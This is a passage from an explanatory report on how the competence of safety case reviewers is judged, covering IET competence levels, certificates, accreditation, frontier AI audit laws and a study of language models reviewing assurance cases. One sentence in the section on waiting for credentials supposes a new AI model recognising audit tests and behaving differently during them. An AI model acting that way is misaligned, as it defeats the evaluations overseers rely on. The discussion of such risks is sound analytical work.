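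The levels also cause difficulty in mixed teams, because they assume that the supervisor is better than the supervised person at the task in question, and in a mixed team that is often true of only some tasks. Suppose the lead assessor is a railway engineer and the team needs a computer vision specialist who has never assessed safety. The specialist would join as a supervised practitioner, and the lead would check the work. That is reasonable for the planning and the report, but the lead knows less about cameras than the specialist does.

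### Rae's criticism

Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, thought the levels were a mistake. In *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Rae (2014) called them "next to useful", evidently meaning useless. He argued that competence frameworks should consider whether someone can carry out a specific task. He imagined a technique called "flobbing" and asked four questions about it. Can I flobb? Can I teach others to flobb or write guidelines for it? Can I be an informed customer for it? Can I review someone else's flobbing? People acquire these abilities separately and demonstrate them in different ways, so the label "expert" does not show which of them a person has.

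The last question matters most for reviewers, because an engineer who has trained twenty pedestrian detectors may never have had to find a flaw in another company's test.

The IET criteria are better on this point than Rae acknowledged, because they treat assessment and procurement as separate kinds of work from design and programming. But the ISA framework blurs this distinction by referring readers to the criteria for people who produce software or hardware when it covers what an assessor should know about either. Those criteria describe how well someone does the work, not how well they judge it.

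One published criterion, which Generowicz quotes to show how detailed the criteria are, also supports Rae's view of levels. It concerns defining the scope of a safety project, and it sets the same requirement for practitioners and experts, who must show from documents how they collected the necessary information. The criterion therefore cannot be used to tell a practitioner from an expert.

Rae also complained that people often cannot qualify for a level without already doing work that requires it. They must either act beyond their competence or stay at their current level. Supervision partly solves this, because a supervised practitioner can do a practitioner's work while someone more experienced checks it. It helps less at expert level, where the expert has overall responsibility.

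Rae objected that guidelines stay vague unless somebody runs a scheme that applies them. In his example, one company rates an employee as a practitioner in fault tree analysis, which uses diagrams to show the possible causes of a failure. Another company needs someone who can read fault trees, explain the notation and describe the method's weaknesses. A course is described as giving a basic understanding. Because the three descriptions use different terms, the second company cannot tell whether the employee or a graduate of the course is suitable. Rae wanted a shared list of precisely worded abilities, with advice on how to acquire and demonstrate each one, and optional sample sets of abilities for particular roles.

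Sandom (2014), who had started the thread to gather opinions for a possible IET revision, replied that employers need a starting point for knowing what good practice is. He did not want any single organisation to be the judge of safety competence, since that would turn the profession into a closed shop. Rae agreed that nobody should have that power. They still disagreed about whether a professional body should standardise how employers describe and recognise competence.

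Kinnersly and Spalding (2010) explain in *Code of Practice and Competencies for ISAs* that the ISA Working Group wanted people to use its framework pragmatically and discouraged its use as a checklist for formal compliance. This is a fair defence of the framework's generality, because the same document has to serve railways, warships and chemical plants. But a framework this general leaves a lot of work to buyers, who may know less about assessment than the people they are hiring.

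Another engineer in the thread, tracyinoz (2014), had seen two projects handle this work differently. In one, a panel assessed each person against technical competencies the project had drawn up itself, and the ratings showed who could work unsupervised and who could act as a technical peer reviewer. The regulator also asked for separate evidence of competence in designing and in testing the overhead electrical equipment. The other project's safety case said only that CVs were available on request. Two projects are limited evidence, but the contrast supports both Sandom and Rae. The first project broadly followed the process in HSE's guidance, as Sandom would have hoped, and it succeeded by turning general advice into a list of specific abilities, as Rae recommended.

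IET's revised *Code of Practice* (2016) sets out the competencies expected for specific tasks and the evidence needed to prove them. It also helps employers set up a competence management system, a subject that HSE's guidance had covered in a separate document in 2007. IET's *Revised guidance on competence for safety related systems practitioners* (2016) promotes the code as a way to assess teams as well as individuals. The code still uses levels, since its description promises "clear levels of expertise and competence". Employers still create and run the schemes, so the IET did not take on the role that Rae wanted for a professional body.

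The code is 138 pages long, and the 61508 Association reports that many people found it daunting. The IET's *Guidance Framework for Competence Management* (2022) is 20 pages and easier to start with, but it covers engineering in general and concentrates on how to run a competence system.

### ABB's scheme for assessors

ABB built the kind of scheme that Rae thought guidelines needed, though only for its own staff. The company designs emergency shutdown and similar systems at centres in 25 countries, mainly for the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. An assessor from outside the project team examines each safety project at three stages. Nunns describes in *Functional Safety Assessments & IEC 61508* how ABB used the British documents to decide who may be an assessor.

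Candidates must already work in one of the centres, have at least two years' experience of safety projects and have taken ABB's courses on the standards. A degree, auditing experience and an external certificate in functional safety are desirable but optional. Each candidate submits a detailed CV and evidence of competence in seven core areas, such as software, system architecture and the oil and gas industry. The centre's manager and ABB's global functional safety manager review the evidence and may interview the candidate. Those who reach the threshold become provisional assessors.

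They then take a three-day course. They spend two-thirds of it in groups, assessing a real project that ABB has anonymised and seeded with errors and omissions. They also complete individual multiple-choice exercises. ABB gives them checklists for later use but warns them not to let a checklist drive the assessment.

After the course, provisional assessors carry out real assessments while the global manager's team observes and gives feedback on their planning, analysis and findings. They gain full status after an agreed number of these assessments.

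Candidates do the work under observation during the provisional stage, which addresses Rae's complaint about having to do the work before qualifying for it. The scheme also tests assessment separately from design. ABB's list of 15 assessment skills includes recognising incomplete, inaccurate and misleading information, which is closer to what the shuttle's reviewer needs than most of the ISA titles. The list does not include statistics, and it covers argument only as the assessor's ability to construct one for their own verdict, not to find the weak step in someone else's.

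The scheme is precise partly because its scope is narrow. ABB's assessors examine one type of system, in a few related industries, against a known standard, and they work for the company whose projects they assess. A reviewer of the shuttle would have none of that familiarity. But any employer could copy the seeded project, which shows how many known flaws a candidate finds, something a CV can't show. Nunns does not report how many ABB's candidates found, or whether anyone failed for missing too many.

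## What do certificates, registers and accreditation show?

ABB watches its provisional assessors at work before trusting them. The shuttle company can't do that with an outside reviewer it needs next month, so it will probably start with the credentials on each candidate's CV. There are four kinds, each backed by a different body.

| Credential | Who vouches | What they vouch for |
|---|---|---|
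| Certification of persons | A training or certification company | The person met set requirements, usually a course, an examination and some experience |
| Professional registration | An engineering institution | Peers judged the person's skills, experience and conduct against the profession's standard |
| Accreditation | A national accreditation body | An organisation is competent to carry out assessments |
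| Authorisation | An employer | The person may do a particular job in that organisation |

For each of the four, a buyer can ask whether the candidate had to review a safety case and have someone competent mark the result.

### Certificates in functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its job, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has certified people in it since 2004. According to its *Functional Safety Training & Cybersecurity*, more than 30,000 engineers have taken its courses, counting those in a newer cybersecurity programme.

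TÜV Rheinland's *FS Engineer* requires candidates for the main certificate to have an engineering degree and three years' experience in functional safety, attend a whole course and pass its examination. For courses on process plant, a letter from an employer can replace the degree. The course typically takes three days, with the examination on the fourth. Other firms teach the courses and write the material and examinations, which TÜV Rheinland approves. Rockwell Automation's *Functional Safety for Machinery Engineer Certification* gives a pass mark of 70% for one of these courses.

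TÜV Rheinland's senior certificate, *FS Expert*, has no examination of its own. Applicants need ten years' experience, the FS Engineer certificate, two references and a case study of five to ten pages. One of the company's senior experts then interviews them for one to two hours. Many of the other criteria involve spreading knowledge, for example by training colleagues, speaking at conferences or sitting on standards committees. An applicant could meet all these requirements without ever having found a flaw in someone else's safety case.

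The Certified Functional Safety Expert (CFSE) certificate is older. TÜV SÜD, another German testing company, developed it in 2000 with exida, a functional safety firm that now runs it. In 2015 exida required ten years' experience, or seven with a bachelor's degree in engineering. The examination lasted six hours, with half the marks for short answers and a case study and half for multiple choice. Candidates needed 80% overall and at least 70% in the written half, so anyone who got only 70% there needed 90% in the multiple choice. Two graders marked each paper without knowing whose it was, although the second could see the first one's comments. exida's *I Failed the CFSE Exam, HELP!* announced new questions and partly automatic grading in 2020, so some of these details may have changed.

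The case study may be the part of these examinations most like a review. But CFSE candidates chose which of about 20 written questions to answer, so a pass did not show that they could handle the subjects they avoided.

In a post, Exida criticises programmes that teach a class and then test people on the same material. This is a reasonable worry about TÜV Rheinland's course providers, although TÜV Rheinland also looks at the results before issuing a certificate. Exida also has a commercial interest, since it sells courses and study guides to CFSE candidates. Most comparisons of the certificates come from organisations that sell the certificates, and Generowicz doubts that these comparisons are entirely disinterested.

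A certificate in UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, would cover a subject closer to the shuttle. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Certified Autonomy Safety Professional Training* describes a four-day online course with an optional two-hour examination. Participants learn to specify development activities, plan tests and build a method for a safety case, which are mainly an author's skills. Candidates get their results immediately, so the examination is unlikely to include a written critique that an expert has to mark.

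UL 4600 also gives the assessor a narrow role. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard requires an independent assessor, who may come from inside the company and who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The developer's team does the detailed technical assessment. An assessor could therefore do this job properly on the shuttle and still rely on the developer's engineers to notice the shared camera.

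### What an examination can measure

Engineers often asked Generowicz, an Australian safety engineer who holds the FS Expert certificate, whether the CFSE or the TÜV Rheinland certificate was better. He answered that both are well respected but each is essentially a sign of training and knowledge, not of competence.

He argues mainly that a written examination can test only some of the abilities the work needs. The table applies six examples from his lists to the shuttle.

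| Ability | Can an examination test it, according to Generowicz? | What it would mean for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Understand common cause failures | Yes | Explain how one fault can disable two systems |
| Calculate a probability of failure | Yes | Combine the failure rates of the detector and the brake |
| Interpret the relevance of failure data | No | Notice that every brake trial used a clean lens |
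| Verify work by tracing it to its inputs | No | Follow "8 metres" back to a test record |
| Assess how a change affects safety | No | See that a cheaper camera would affect the emergency brake |
| Assess competence | No | Notice that nobody on the team understands cameras |

The shuttle's shared camera in the first row is a textbook common cause failure, and a certified engineer could probably define the term. But a candidate answering an exam question about common causes already knows what to look for, whereas a reviewer is given a safety case that presents the detector and the brake as separate systems.

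Generowicz's division fits ordinary examinations better than examinations in general. ABB's course gave candidates a real project with errors added, and an examiner could test several of Generowicz's "No" abilities the same way. Abilities that take months to show, such as leading a team, would still be hard to test in an examination.

Some certifying organisations describe their certificates much as he does. The International Society of Automation, an American engineering body, told him that its functional safety certificates recognise education only. UL Solutions' *Guide to Professional and eXpert Personnel Recertification* calls its certification "evidence of formal competency", but explains that a certificate shows the holder has the necessary knowledge of the standards. Exida calls the CFSE the best demonstration of competency in the world, but supports this by describing how strict the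 examination is, not how well CFSE holders have done their work since.

Generowicz also cites an analysis of 35 major industrial accidents between 1987 and 2012, which attributed at least 90% of them to several systematic failures, meaning faults in how people specified, designed or ran the system. He thinks the underlying problems are usually managerial, while almost all the courses are for technical staff. The accidents show that technical training leaves something out, but not whether certified engineers perform better than uncertified ones.

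To find out whether certified reviewers detect more flaws, researchers would have to give the same flawed safety case to certified and uncertified reviewers and compare what they found. The two groups would need similar experience, because the CFSE requires years of work experience, and that alone might explain why certified reviewers did better.

A certificate can still be useful as a minimum. Someone who has passed one of these examinations has encountered the vocabulary of the standards and done the common calculations. A buyer can check this easily without knowing the subject, which helps when there are forty applicants and no time to interview them all at length. Generowicz partly agrees. He says that training underpins competence and that TÜV Rheinland aimed its FS Engineer programme at a broad market, not an elite.

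A minimum standard works only if the buyer also checks what it doesn't cover. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) tells buyers to engage only demonstrably competent assessors, and says that the people who judge this should be competent to do so. It refers buyers to the group's competency framework and does not name any certificate as sufficient evidence of competence.

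### Chartered Engineer

Chartered Engineer is a British professional title. The Engineering Council, which regulates the profession, sets the standard and keeps the register, and institutions such as the IET assess candidates. Candidates normally have a master's-level education in engineering or show that they have learned as much at work. They write an account of their work, and experienced engineers read it and interview them. The standard covers technical knowledge, problem solving, leadership, communication and professional commitment. Chartered Engineers have to keep learning and follow their institution's code of conduct, but they don't sit an examination to stay on the register.

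Registration is therefore based on real work, as Generowicz would want. He cites the Australian equivalent, Chartered Professional Engineer, as a successful example of judging competence by evidence. Its candidates write reports on episodes from their careers. Registration also covers conduct. An institution can discipline its members, which gives a registered reviewer a reason not to give in to pressure from a project.

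However, the title covers every branch of engineering, so a bridge designer and a safety assessor may both hold it. A candidate who assesses safety for a living may well describe in the interview a safety case they reviewed. But the interviewers hear the candidate's own account, and they can't tell what the candidate missed unless they have read the same safety case.

The title makes sense as one of the ISA Working Group's criteria for a lead assessor, who has to take responsibility and stand up to clients, but it does not help the shuttle company find out whether the lead understands braking on ice.

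### Watching assessors at work

Accreditation applies to the organisation that supplies the reviewers. EU Regulation 402/2013 requires anyone making a significant change to a railway to have an independent assessment body check how they have managed the risks. The body must be accredited or officially recognised, and must meet ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies.

Canada applies the same standard to the firms that assess its railways. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance* (2021) calls these firms "Independent Safety Assessors", which could mislead a buyer into thinking that each individual assessor is accredited. The accreditation covers the firm, and an individual who works there may have only recently joined.

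The Council does look at individuals, though, because it regards their competence as the most important part of the work. At least once a year it sends someone to watch one of the firm's assessors carry out a real assessment. The observer examines the assessor's documents and equipment beforehand, goes to the site and later examines the report. If the assessor does no work on site, the Council reviews every part of the assessment on paper.

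A firm cannot easily choose a simple job for the visit. An assessment under Canada's method for managing railway risk should cover a significant change to the railway, or the most complex change available that year. A new firm receives only conditional accreditation and has six months to complete one successful witnessed assessment. During that time it may not make decisions under the programme unless the Council is present.

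Of all the schemes described here, this comes closest to marking a real review. The observer checks that the assessor has the right documents, applies the method properly, shows the competence recorded by the firm and follows the reporting procedures. The observer does not have to check whether the assessor reached the right verdict. In a review of the shuttle, an observer who had not studied the wiring might see every step done correctly and not realise that the assessor had missed the shared camera.

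The Council watches a different assessor each time until it has seen them all. At the minimum of one a year, it would take twelve years, or three full accreditation cycles, to see every assessor at a firm with twelve. The Council can schedule more visits and takes the number of assessors into account, but a buyer should still ask whether it has watched the person who will do the work, and on what kind of system.

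### Permission from an employer

An employer can assess competence more narrowly than a certification company, because it knows which job the person will do. Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the part of the British Ministry of Defence that buys and supports equipment, formally delegates safety responsibilities to named staff. Some of them make safety recommendations and give the final signature on certain safety documents. They have to judge safety evidence, although they are not independent assessors.

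Henstridge (2024), in *Acquisition Safety Assessment of Safety Delegated (SD) Assignment Holders*, explains to assessors how to decide whether someone is fit to hold a safety delegation. The document states that DE&S needs to put the right people in the right posts consistently, but "currently we cannot".

Candidates send in a CV, their letter of delegation and a form describing their evidence. The standard specification also requires registration as an Incorporated Engineer, a title on the same register as Chartered Engineer but with less demanding criteria. One or more assessors read the evidence, look for gaps and then interview the candidate for 30 to 45 minutes.

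The interview covers five areas, from leadership to knowledge of the equipment, which leaves six to nine minutes for each. In one area, systems thinking, the candidate is supposed to show all 18 of the listed good signs and none of the 17 bad ones. No assessor could check all 35 properly in nine minutes, so the result must depend heavily on the written evidence and on which questions the assessor picks.

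Some of the sample questions are good ones to ask a reviewer. Assessors can ask what a person who signs a safety case bases the decision on, or when the candidate last refused to sign one and what happened next. They can also ask how the candidate has used statistics in a safety decision, or when the candidate was able to dismiss a comparison with an earlier accident. Henstridge tells assessors to look for real examples and not just theory.

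As with Chartered Engineer, the candidate describes past reviews but does not carry one out. Someone who once refused to sign a safety case for a bad reason could still describe the refusal convincingly. However, assessors may add to the sample questions, so they could give the candidate two pages of a flawed safety case and ask what is wrong with it.

An assessor can record one of three results. "Competent" lasts for up to five years, or until the person changes post. "Not Yet Competent" means the person may not hold the delegation. "Competent with Caveat(s)" lets someone start work under time-limited conditions, such as having a competent colleague check their most important documents. A company that issues certificates cannot set such conditions, because it does not control the holder's work.

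Authorisation is more open to a conflict of interest than the other credentials, because the senior colleague who delegates the responsibility may also be the only assessor and may badly need the post filled. More senior safety posts require at least two assessors. A candidate who disagrees with the result cannot formally appeal, but can complain informally and then use the ordinary grievance process.

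Generowicz's own firm, I&E Systems, has used a similar approach since 2004, based on the British competence criteria. Engineers assess themselves, and a qualified assessor then checks documents they produced at work. These must be recent, relevant to the kind of system and verifiably the engineer's own work. When planning a project, the manager assigns each activity to people competent to do it, and anyone who still needs supervision may not sign a document as approved. Generowicz reports that the criteria work well, but he does not compare his firm with those that rely on certificates.

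### What credentials cost

Cost is the most obvious barrier. The FS Expert certificate costs €5,000 and is valid for three years. An FS Engineer pays €400 for the first renewal and €1,100 for the second, including the examination.

Experience can be a harder barrier. Exida says that many employers require a CFSE for safety work, but candidates need years of safety experience before they can become one. If every employer did this, nobody could gain the experience to qualify. TÜV Rheinland softens the problem by letting people take the examination early and sending the certificate once they have three years' experience, while exida offers a lower certificate to people with two.

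If every reviewer of the shuttle's safety case had to hold the certificate, the rule could exclude the person the team lacks. A computer vision specialist who has tested pedestrian detectors for ten years but never worked in functional safety cannot become an FS Engineer for another three years. The company could instead require the certificate from only one member of the review team.

Credentials can also give buyers false reassurance, partly because the titles are so alike. The Art of Service's *Certified Functional Safety Expert Training with Practical Resources and Tools* offers a "Certified Functional Safety Expert" certificate to people who complete its course. Exida's certificate has the same name, so the two would look identical on a CV. Risknowlogy, another training company, requires 40 hours' experience, two case studies, two references and an interview for its "Certified Professional"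 title, while exida's professional certificate requires two years' experience.

Public lists of certificate holders help if the buyer checks the dates. TÜV Rheinland publishes the names of everyone with a valid FS Engineer certificate. In May 2026, UL Solutions' *UL Certified Autonomy Safety Professionals and eXperts* listed 26 holders of its certificate in machine learning, and 17 of them were past their renewal date.

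TÜV Rheinland's *FAQ* also allows holders of its title to use it on a business card or in an email signature, but not on technical documents. The *FAQ* gives no reason, but a title beside the signature on a safety assessment could easily suggest that TÜV Rheinland endorsed the verdict.

Certificates can also fall behind the standards they cover. An engineer who passes the FS Engineer examination in December 2026, shortly before the third edition of IEC 61508 is due, will have studied the second edition. The certificate lasts until 2031, and the engineer can then renew it for five years with an employer's letter and a description of recent projects. The next examination is in 2036, nine years after the new edition, and a pass covers another ten years.

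Other companies renew certificates more often. UL Solutions renews them every three years, but lets holders choose an examination, more training, 15 hours of teaching, a case study or two published articles. TÜV NORD, a third German testing company, also renews every three years, and for some of its functional safety certificates it requires a one-day update workshop and a written test. Every holder of those certificates would therefore learn of a new edition within about three years.

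Renewing a certificate more often helps only with subjects on its syllabus. TÜV Rheinland offers the FS Engineer certificate in six topics, including machinery, process hazards and automotive systems. None is devoted to machine learning, so an engineer could renew the certificate throughout a career without ever having to judge whether a dataset of 50,000 summer images is sufficient.

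## Are there enough reviewers who understand machine learning?

The shuttle company needs a reviewer who can judge both its test images and its argument, and no certificate identifies people who can do both. Such reviewers are probably rare, but nobody seems to have counted them. The evidence for a shortage comes mostly from employers' complaints, lawyers' forecasts and estimates for a much larger workforce.

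### Signs of a shortage

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the fullest official account of this question. It covers AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and reporting whether AI systems are trustworthy. An estimated 12,500 people in Britain do this work, at more than 500 companies. Firms told the government they had difficulty finding people with the full range of skills, including machine learning, law, governance and standards. Small firms in particular struggled to attract and keep such people.

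These reports are believable but hard to interpret. The roadmap doesn't give the number of vacancies, the salaries offered or how long posts stay empty. A firm that can't fill a post may be facing a shortage of candidates or may be offering too little money. Some of the difficulty may come from looking for every skill in one person. A review team can divide machine learning, law and safety engineering among its members, so a shortage of people with all three skills need not limit the number of reviews.

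The figure of 12,500 is no better a guide to the supply of safety case reviewers. AI assurance includes checking software for bias, testing how well a model performs and certifying that a company manages its AI properly, and few of the people doing this work will ever review a safety case. Britain would have 250 reviewers if one in 50 did, or 25 if one in 500 did, and the roadmap gives no basis for choosing between these numbers. The estimate also leaves out people who could learn the job, such as a railway assessor willing to study machine learning.

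Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is more informative because it looked at what firms do. Firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, since the available courses have little practical use for auditors or cost too much. An auditor trained this way may be very good, but another employer will find it hard to tell. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, though this doesn't show that the holders are incompetent.

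Safety engineers complained of a shortage before machine learning became a large part of their work. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018), the researchers invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, including two assessors from an American federal agency that certifies systems. "Scarcity of experienced personnel" was one of the three main difficulties they found. The interviewees mostly meant a shortage of people to write safety cases. They found the diagrams in a safety case easy to read, but thought that constructing a convincing argument took special skill and long experience. They also blamed secrecy, because companies publish few real safety cases for newcomers to learn from. Nine people can't establish the size of a shortage, but their answers suggest that experienced people were already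 scarce when machine learning added another requirement.

For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, independence may be scarcer than expertise. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that many experts own shares in the companies that an auditor would examine. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people, but including them without safeguards creates a conflict of interest. As a compromise, they propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and requiring other team members to disclose theirs. People who have recently left an AI company could do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it.

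Regulators compete with industry for the same people. Leveson doubted that the United States could find or afford enough regulators able to evaluate safety cases, and Brundage and colleagues share part of that worry. They want a new body to oversee AI auditors and to pay more than government salaries, because it would be recruiting against a very rich industry.

Some of the apparent shortage of reviewers comes from how companies use them. According to the roadmap, assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need because clients worry about trade secrets or have never organised the relevant records. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent part of their four person-months reconstructing documents that may already have existed inside the company. Reviewers who received the right documents at the start could review more cases in a year.

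Fear of being sued could also reduce the supply of reviewers. An auditor's fee is small compared with the sums at stake, and an AI company might sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors could reasonably turn down the riskiest systems for this reason. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, designed so that someone remains liable for any harm. Training more people in machine learning would not solve this problem or improve poor access to information.

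### What new laws ask of auditors

Demand is growing on a timetable set by law. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence". This includes experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety.

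That clause covers the firm's experience, not the individual's ability. A firm could point to the specialists it has hired, but the buyer would still have to find out whether they can spot a flaw in an argument. The act does require the report to list the people involved and the lead auditor to sign it. It also forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bans fees that depend on the result.

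The audit differs from a safety case review. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which requires the developer, among other things, to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. An auditor could confirm that the company had carried out its risk assessment on time, with the right people in charge, without deciding whether the assessment was correct. This is closer to the work of a certification body's assessor than to that of an independent safety assessor. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, so a capable one would be well placed to notice a weak argument, but the act, as Latham & Watkins describe it, doesn't require the auditor to look for one.

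The number of audits will probably be small. The act covers every developer of a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit, and few companies meet both conditions. Even so, Latham & Watkins expects the competence and independence rules to limit the choice of auditors considerably at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit or may be too close to the developers. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now and to consider whether cybersecurity auditors could learn enough about frontier models by 2028.

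The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, goes further, arguing that the audits have no standard method, no agreed standards of evidence and no class of auditors with credentials, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The group has an interest in stressing the obstacles to regulating its industry, but the British roadmap found much the same about credentials.

Some companies have much less time than Illinois allows. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Nobody can train an auditor in a few weeks, so these companies will all have to choose at the same time from people who already do similar work.

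Automated vehicles may add to the demand, and that work would involve actual safety cases. In January 2025 the American road safety regulator proposed AV STEP, a programme in which participating companies would need an independent assessment of the safety cases for their automated vehicles. The shuttle's developer could then have to compete for reviewers with much larger car companies.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that a requirement to audit attracts people into the field, but encourages auditors to cut corners if demand grows faster than the field can meet it. They therefore want independent watchdogs to publish figures, at least quarterly, on how much auditing capacity exists and how quickly it is growing. They also want to know how often auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions, because this would give some idea of how reliable the reviews are, as well as how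 many the field could produce.

### Why Britain is starting with individuals

The British government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. In its roadmap, the government chose to begin with the people.

Certifying processes seemed premature because assurance firms tailor their methods to each client and nobody has settled which methods are best. A certificate could suggest agreement where there is none, and it would make firms slower to change a method that turned out to be poor. Certification could also be expensive. In cybersecurity, certification under one international scheme took six months to a year on average, and many companies decided they could not afford it.

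Firms are similarly difficult to accredit. AI assurance covers so many services that UKAS would struggle to write one set of requirements for all of them, and few technical standards exist for it to assess firms against. UKAS has started with a narrow part of the field by piloting accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Such a certificate would show that the shuttle company had a sound process for managing its detector, but not that the detector could recognise a pedestrian in the snow.

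Registering individuals would help firms show clients that they employ capable people, and would give newcomers a recognisable career. But the government's objections to the other two routes also apply to this one. If experts disagree about how to audit an AI system, an examiner will have trouble deciding who can do it well. The roadmap therefore delays the examination. A code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills come first, and a certificate or register comes later, perhaps starting with AI auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

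A consortium has been working on these foundations since June 2026. BCS, the professional body formerly called the British Computer Society, leads it and helped write Britain's first competence criteria for safety engineers in 1999. Other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The consortium will run for an initial year. BCS says the products due by the end of that year include a skills and competencies framework, a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process and a statement of what information different kinds of assurance require.

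The framework and the code were still in preparation in late September 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an industry meeting to test the draft framework against practitioners' experience, listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems.

The framework could be useful to a company like the shuttle's if it covers safety arguments, which is uncertain. The roadmap names cybersecurity, data science, software development, internal auditing and privacy as neighbouring fields whose training the scheme should take into account. BCS gives a similar, shorter list. Neither list includes safety engineering, and no safety engineering body is among the consortium's founding members. These lists are only examples, and BCS has known the safety field for decades. But if the framework covers only the named fields, it may describe someone who can test the detector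 thoroughly but has never been taught to ask what the detector shares with the emergency brake.

### A proposed accreditation scheme for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme only for frontier AI. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, auditing methods and ethics. Above this, auditors could earn endorsements in specialities such as testing a model's capabilities, alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend), cybersecurity and biosecurity. Firms could gain accreditation if they employed enough accredited people and had a sound system for managing quality.

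The specialities suit the way review teams work. A firm auditing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon would need a biosecurity specialist, but the specialist would not have to understand every other part of the audit. A lead auditor would coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the result. People without accreditation could still do limited technical tasks. The shuttle company's computer vision specialist, who would have to wait three years for a certificate in functional safety, could join such a team at once.

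The scheme would draw on universities to find enough auditors. Many graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have much of the technical skill needed for an audit, and some would welcome the income and experience. They would take extra training and work on audits alongside their research. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the field can grow fast enough without them.

This is probably the quickest way to add people who understand machine learning, but their ability to review a safety case would depend on the extra training. In the DeepMind review, experience of safety assurance as well as AI seemed to help people spot problems. The proposed specialities do not include safety engineering or the analysis of arguments, so the basic tier would have to teach both. Independence is also a problem, because a student who hopes to work for an AI company next year has a reason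 to avoid criticising it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that movement between auditors and developers raises questions for this part of the plan.

They also suggest a good way to check auditors' work. The body overseeing them could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Unlike the observer in Canada's railway scheme, a second auditor of the shuttle would have a real chance of finding the shared camera and showing that the first had missed it. But each repeated audit would take up an auditor who could have been working on a new one, so while auditors were scarce, the overseer could have only a sample of audits repeated.

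Some of the report's contributors work for METR, UL Solutions and other organisations that assess AI systems or might do so under the scheme. They know the work well, and their employers could gain from a rule that requires more assessments.

### The argument for waiting

The British government thinks it "may be premature" to set up a regulated professional body for AI assurance, partly because nobody has decided which jobs the profession includes. Testing a chatbot for bias, checking a hospital's records of its AI systems and reviewing the shuttle's safety case may require quite different skills. If people doing all three jobs held the same title, the shuttle company could not tell from it who was able to review its safety case, just as it cannot tell from the title Chartered Engineer.

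The speed of change is another reason. Standards bodies take years to update a standard, as Brundage and colleagues observe, while AI can change substantially in months. An examination written in 2026 might test methods that should no longer be used in 2028. People also tend to work towards whatever a scheme measures. If accreditation depended on knowing a list of tests, auditors would learn the list and might become less likely to notice that a new model could recognise those tests and behave differently during them.

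A compulsory credential would also make the shortage worse at first. Nobody would hold it on the day it came into force, and some of the best reviewers might be too busy reviewing to apply.

Delay also causes problems. Anyone who will lead an audit in Illinois in 2028 should be learning now, and without an agreed description of the job, they will learn whatever their employer happens to teach. Meanwhile, buyers will rely on reputation, which favours the few organisations that have already published reviews and makes it harder for new ones to start.

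The two positions are easier to reconcile if the scheme separates knowledge that lasts from knowledge that does not. In ten years, reviewers will still need to find an unstated premise, trace a claim to its evidence and work out what 20,000 hours without an injury show. An examiner could test those abilities today. Methods for testing the newest models change much faster, so a credential in them should perhaps last only a year or not be offered until practice settles. The tiers that Brundage and colleagues propose would allow a lasting basic qualification with short-lived endorsements, although their proposal does not include different periods of validity.

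### How well language models review safety cases

If reviewers are scarce, a company might have a language model review the safety case. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested how useful such reviews would be. They chose four published assurance cases from medicine, vehicles and computing, and converted the diagrams into structured text. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then reviewed each case.

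The models applied four criteria from SCSC's standard for argument diagrams: whether the argument was easy to follow, correctly structured, complete and clear enough to understand, and able to withstand criticism. For each criterion, the researchers tried three kinds of instruction: a plain request, a request with detailed steps, and the same steps with an example of a finished review. They ran every combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

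One of the researchers, who had agreed guidelines with a colleague, then rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The ratings covered how informative each review was, how free of invented or nonsensical statements, and how useful to someone working on the case. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. Its average ratings with the steps and the example were as follows:

| What the model checked | Informative | Free of invention | Useful |
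|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader follow the argument? | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Is the structure correct? | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Is it complete and clear? | 1.25 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Does it stand up to criticism? | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |

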